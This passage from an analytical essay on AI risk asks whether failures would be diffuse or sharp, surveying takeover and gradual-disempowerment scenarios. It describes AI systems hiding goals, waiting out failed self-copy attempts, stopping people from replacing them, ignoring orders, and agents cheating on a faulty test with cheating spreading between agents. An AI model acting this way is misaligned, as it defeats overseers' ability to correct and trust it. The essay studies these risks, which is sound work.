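Measurement may be getting harder in general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR finds it increasingly difficult to measure the abilities that matter for AI research. Subtle faults are usually harder to test for than abilities.

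### Making capability wait

If developers can't speed up correction enough, they could slow capability growth to match it. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

A limit on loss alone would leave much of the growth in capability unrestrained. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that open models with the same loss have improved on the ECI about 52% as fast as the best open models overall. If leading companies' models behave the same way, which is far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies would also have a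 reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. For the flattering assistant this could be a step backwards, because training on user approval happens at that later stage of training.

The choice of milestones matters as much as the limits, because a company could prove that it can detect deception and sabotage without ever checking for mild flattery.

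## Would a catastrophic miss be diffuse or sharp?

If every catastrophe began with a sharp miss, it might be enough to detect sabotage but not mild flattery. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether catastrophes would begin that way. Some expect a slow decline that nobody can date, and others expect a sudden takeover without any useful warning. More hopeful writers expect sharp misses to come early, while AI systems are still too weak to do great damage, so that people learn to prevent worse ones. A long period of weakening might also make a sudden break possible. Diffuse errors seriously threaten iterative correction if the danger is a slow decline or a slow weakening. In a sudden takeover, correction fails because there is no useful warning, whether or not earlier errors were diffuse.

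### A decline that nobody can date

In Christiano's first scenario and in the paper on gradual disempowerment, people lose control a little at a time. When the loss is this diffuse, iterative correction fails because no event ever prompts people to look for the fault.

Even a slow decline might end in violence. A commenter on *What failure looks like* complained that Christiano's wording leads readers to imagine a future without robot armies. The commenter argued that every effective army would be automated by that stage, so AI systems with bad goals would control military force and could use it to take whatever people still had. The sharp event would come at the end of the decline, too late for anyone to learn from it.

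In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course before then. Once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have nobody else to do it. The AI workers could also stop them from undoing the change, and most would want to stop them. This part of the argument depends on a goal error, because workers that wanted what their owners wanted would let themselves be replaced.

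Analyses of how humanity might survive AI can overlook this route. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways to survive: technical obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, people ban it, powerful systems turn out to have safe goals, or people reliably control the systems that don't. In their model, any one of these is enough. Vredenburgh objects that this is true of sudden risks but not of accumulating ones. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies and governments would keep adopting existing systems, which could still weaken institutions that depend on one another.

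The example of the flattering assistant supports the objection, since a technical obstacle to better AI would not make the assistant less flattering. But a halt to progress would still help, because in the worked model people had much more time to repair an error when its reach grew slowly.

### One attempt that counts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must succeed at their first attempt to control an AI system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. Developers can experiment on weaker systems as often as they like, but the conditions differ from those of that first attempt because people can survive a failure.

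Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI) with an analogy to lending money. You can't find out whether someone is fit to look after a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that developers learn from earlier systems, only that they can learn enough to rely on.

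One of his examples is a correction that went wrong. Nobody could go and repair Viking 1, a NASA probe on Mars, so its engineers built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact. The makers of the flattering assistant could make a similar mistake if they tried to improve the AI system that audits it and the new auditor approved of everything, including itself.

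Gradual progress doesn't answer the argument either. German troops entered France in 1940 one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its fortifications before the next battalion arrived. The margin for error can also be very thin. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction sustains itself once each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before, but the reactor explodes if each generation is more than about 0.65% larger. Enrico Fermi stopped at 0.06% because his team had worked this out in advance. A less knowledgeable team that raised the power in small steps would have seen encouraging results until the reactor exploded.

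If catastrophe comes from a system that waits for a chance to take over, iterative correction fails however quickly people can notice diffuse errors. Removing every trace of flattery from other systems, for example, would not help much.

Critics mostly accept that there may be a first attempt that counts, but question how different it would be from earlier ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the disagreement is quantitative, about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems carries over, and that the essay has no argument that could settle it. In a discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, someone who shares Yudkowsky's worry found that the disagreement was little more than a "brute difference in intuition". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls a takeover plausible but rejects the case for putting its probability above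 98%.

In the trustee comparison, a thief has a reason to wait for the larger sum, whereas an honest but careless bookkeeper makes much the same mistakes with ten dollars as with a billion. Experience with weak systems is therefore a poor guide to a system that plans ahead and conceals its goals, but a better guide to one that just has bad habits. The flattering assistant is the second kind, and its makers' problem is that they haven't noticed the fault, even though it shows up in tests they already run.

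A takeover could also come from more than one system. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes four ways AI systems could gain the power to disempower humanity. A single system might do it alone, several might have to coordinate, or many might do it without a common plan, by all seeking power either within a short period or over a long one. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system is ever in a position to take over. That would remove the clearest case of a single critical attempt, but it would do less to prevent systems from failing together without coordinating.

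### Failures that come early and small

In his earlier report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith expected corrective feedback from the failures of weaker systems to help. He roughly estimated that if AI systems with bad goals sought power and did more than a trillion dollars of damage, there was a 40% chance that this would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, so he thought people would probably stop it.

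This is the best case for iterative correction. It requires early failures to resemble later ones, but it doesn't require anyone to notice diffuse errors. If a system tries to copy itself to another computer and fails, its developers can study the attempt. A more capable system might predict that a failed attempt would lead to retraining, and wait. Warnings could therefore become rarer as the danger grew, and developers could mistake this for success.

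People also have to act on the warnings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that after a series of "warning shots", about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced automated AI development. The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. This is decent evidence that sharp incidents alarm the people best placed to understand them. But the tools they requested did not yet exist, and several more steps would be needed before anything was repaired.

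Accidents are less useful as warnings about accumulating harm. Vredenburgh gives the financial system as an example. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. When a bank ran short, it could borrow from the others, which prevented a crisis. Each small shock absorbed this way made the system look sound and led to no stricter rules.

Vredenburgh proposes testing the whole system without waiting for an accident. Central banks now run stress tests to calculate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. A government could similarly ask what would happen if one popular AI assistant gave banks, schools and hospitals advice that was all wrong in the same direction. Researchers have not yet developed good tests of this kind, and a stress test can reveal only the weaknesses that its designers thought to test for.

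Caution about individual decisions is not enough to keep the total risk low. Suppose a government forbids any use of AI with more than a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and companies propose 500 uses, each with an independent chance of 0.01%. Every proposal is well below the limit, but the chance that at least one contributes to a catastrophe is almost 5%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid a sufficiently likely and serious harm, leaves open whether to judge the uses one at a time or all together. A politician who wants the economic benefits can choose to judge them one at a time.

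Some people hope that an accident will be serious enough to produce strict regulation but mild enough to survive. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately left safety rules loose to get such an accident would be using the accident's victims as a means to an end. A regulator who didn't intend the accident would have to rely on luck for one of the right severity.

### A long weakening and a sudden break

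Christiano's second scenario combines slow change with a sudden end. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and he argues that a system that seeks influence for its own sake would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thinks they would be hard to remove, because rewarding systems that seem nice would teach an influence-seeking system to seem nice.

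At first, these systems would gain influence mostly by being useful. They would run businesses, advise governments and try to make people happy. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would respond to such failures by tightening controls.

Successful corrections might then hide the remaining danger. Christiano suggests that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, so nothing would prepare them for a large one. This is a problem for optimists, because the same record of small failures and prompt repairs would appear whether correction worked in general or only on the easy cases.

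Meanwhile, society would become so dependent on automated systems that it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Such a failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in response to the shock and make it worse. This would put other systems in situations unlike any in their training, and they would fail too. Influence-seeking systems would no longer benefit from behaving well, because they could gain more from the chaos. They would not need to coordinate, because the same shock would change all their incentives.

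Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which generals give an order and the automated army ignores it. The generals would try to respond through other automated systems, which might ignore them too.

Influence-seeking is a goal error, unlike most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's similar account. The flattering assistant doesn't seek influence, but it could contribute to the weakening by telling managers that their plans to automate everything are sound.

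Iterative correction could still prevent the break if people reduced their dependence on AI in time. They would have to keep staff who can do the work without it. That is expensive, and the expense would be hard to defend after years without a serious failure.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A break of this kind requires many AI systems to go wrong together. That is more likely if their errors are consistent than if they are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind current models make. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and compared its answers with the correct one. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. In the simplest version,

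error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose a business plan deserves 5 out of 10. An assistant that always gives it 7 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4 and its incoherence is 0%. Another assistant gives it 3 half the time and 7 the other half. It has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error is also 4, but its incoherence is 100%. Averaging many answers would bring the erratic assistant's score to about 5 but leave the flattering assistant's at 7. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance likewise fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change.

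The researchers tested o4-mini, o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

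Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller models on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves towards a target in small steps. As model size increased, the models improved faster at finding the right target than at moving steadily towards it.

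Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often look like an industrial accident than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, a carefully planned takeover is less likely, and small, visible failures are more likely to come first. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposed the underlying theory in 2023. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he expected harms such as industrial accidents or misinformation rather than a takeover by a single system. His examples include both sharp and diffuse harms, since an industrial accident is usually sharp and misinformation is very diffuse.

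The forecast goes well beyond the experiments. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. In another model family, Gemma3, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. RobertM also objects that the measure gives only the share of error due to variance, not the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, but this would not show that it was unable to pursue a harmful goal. AI companies are also trying hard to build systems that work steadily towards a goal for days.

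One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure of whether a model makes the same error each time it tries a task. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Other critics had narrower complaints. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment is not enough to establish the conclusion, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines faults with different causes and remedies.

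Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation for diffuse goal errors. They chose tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no meaningful gap between what developers wanted and what they trained the models to do. They worry that when developers train on a badly chosen target, the bias from that target will come to dominate. More capable models make fewer random errors and hit the target more reliably, which leaves the mistake in the target itself. The flattering assistant's target is user approval, so the study gives little reassurance about it, and the warning suggests that better models would flatter more consistently.

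### Errors that spread between agents

Random errors cancel out only if they are independent. Suppose a thousand AI agents each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about 10 fail on an average day, and the number is nearly always between 4 and 16. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of agents, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32. On most days hardly any agents would fail, and on a few days a hundred or more would fail together. A society prepared for 16 failures would have no reason to change its plans until a day with mass failures came.

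Agents can become correlated by learning from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six leading commercial models and about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway was cheating, which is a goal error because the agent pursued a passing result instead of what its instructions asked for.

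Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

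Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

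Not all of this was contagion. In each network, the 11% is about 21 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, but at most six of them could have seen the planted agent's code. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although nobody had shown them how. This suggests that agents can also go wrong together because they face the same difficulty. The comparison between 44% and 2% probably mixes the two causes, but the team experiments changed only what agents saw in the record, so they are strong evidence that cheating spreads.

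Contagion can therefore turn scattered errors into correlated ones, but Vaid's results suggest limits. The network experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The agents that cheated seem to have been responding mostly to what they could see at the time, which would make the cheating easier to stop than a lasting change in their goals.

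The timing of a warning also mattered. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat if it was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was listed as accepted. A company that lets an automated check approve work before anyone examines it may therefore lose its best chance to stop a cheat from spreading.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes signs of the same thing outside the laboratory, where agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from one another through a message board. How strongly the behaviour spread is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

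The flattering assistant's error doesn't have to spread from copy to copy, because every copy has the same training and leans the same way from the start. If half the banks in a country used it to judge loans, they would all be too generous in the same year. Contagion matters more for faults that begin in a few places at random, because it makes the errors all point in the same direction, which is what makes diffuse errors dangerous in total.

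These results make the correlated failure in Christiano's second scenario more plausible, but they don't show that influence-seeking systems exist. They also give one reason for hope, because Vaid found the problem by putting ordinary agents together and watching them, which developers can do before they release a system. Testing agents individually would have missed most of it.

### Where diffuseness itself does the damage

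We can judge how much diffuseness matters by asking what would change if the same fault had shown itself early in one striking event. A sudden takeover that was irreversible from the start would be unaffected. But the early warning could make a great difference to a slow decline, or to a gradual weakening that ended in sudden failure, because people would have started to correct the fault while they still could.

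People might see a decline early and clearly but still be unable to stop it, because acting first would put any country or company at too great a disadvantage. A fault noticed late does not always lead to catastrophe, as leaded petrol showed. The table sorts the possibilities by when people notice the fault and whether they can still undo its effects on society at that point.

| | People can still undo the effects | People can no longer undo the effects |
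|---|---|---|
| Noticed early | Early, small failures. Iterative correction works if people act on the warnings, and diffuseness is not the problem. | A slow decline that people see but nobody can afford to stop. Diffuseness does some of the damage, because it is hard to agree on who should pay. |
| Noticed late | A slow decline that stops short of catastrophe, or a weakening that people discover before the break. Diffuseness makes the harm larger, but correction still comes. | A sudden takeover, where diffuseness plays no part. Also a slow decline or a weakening that people discover too late, where diffuseness does most of the damage. |
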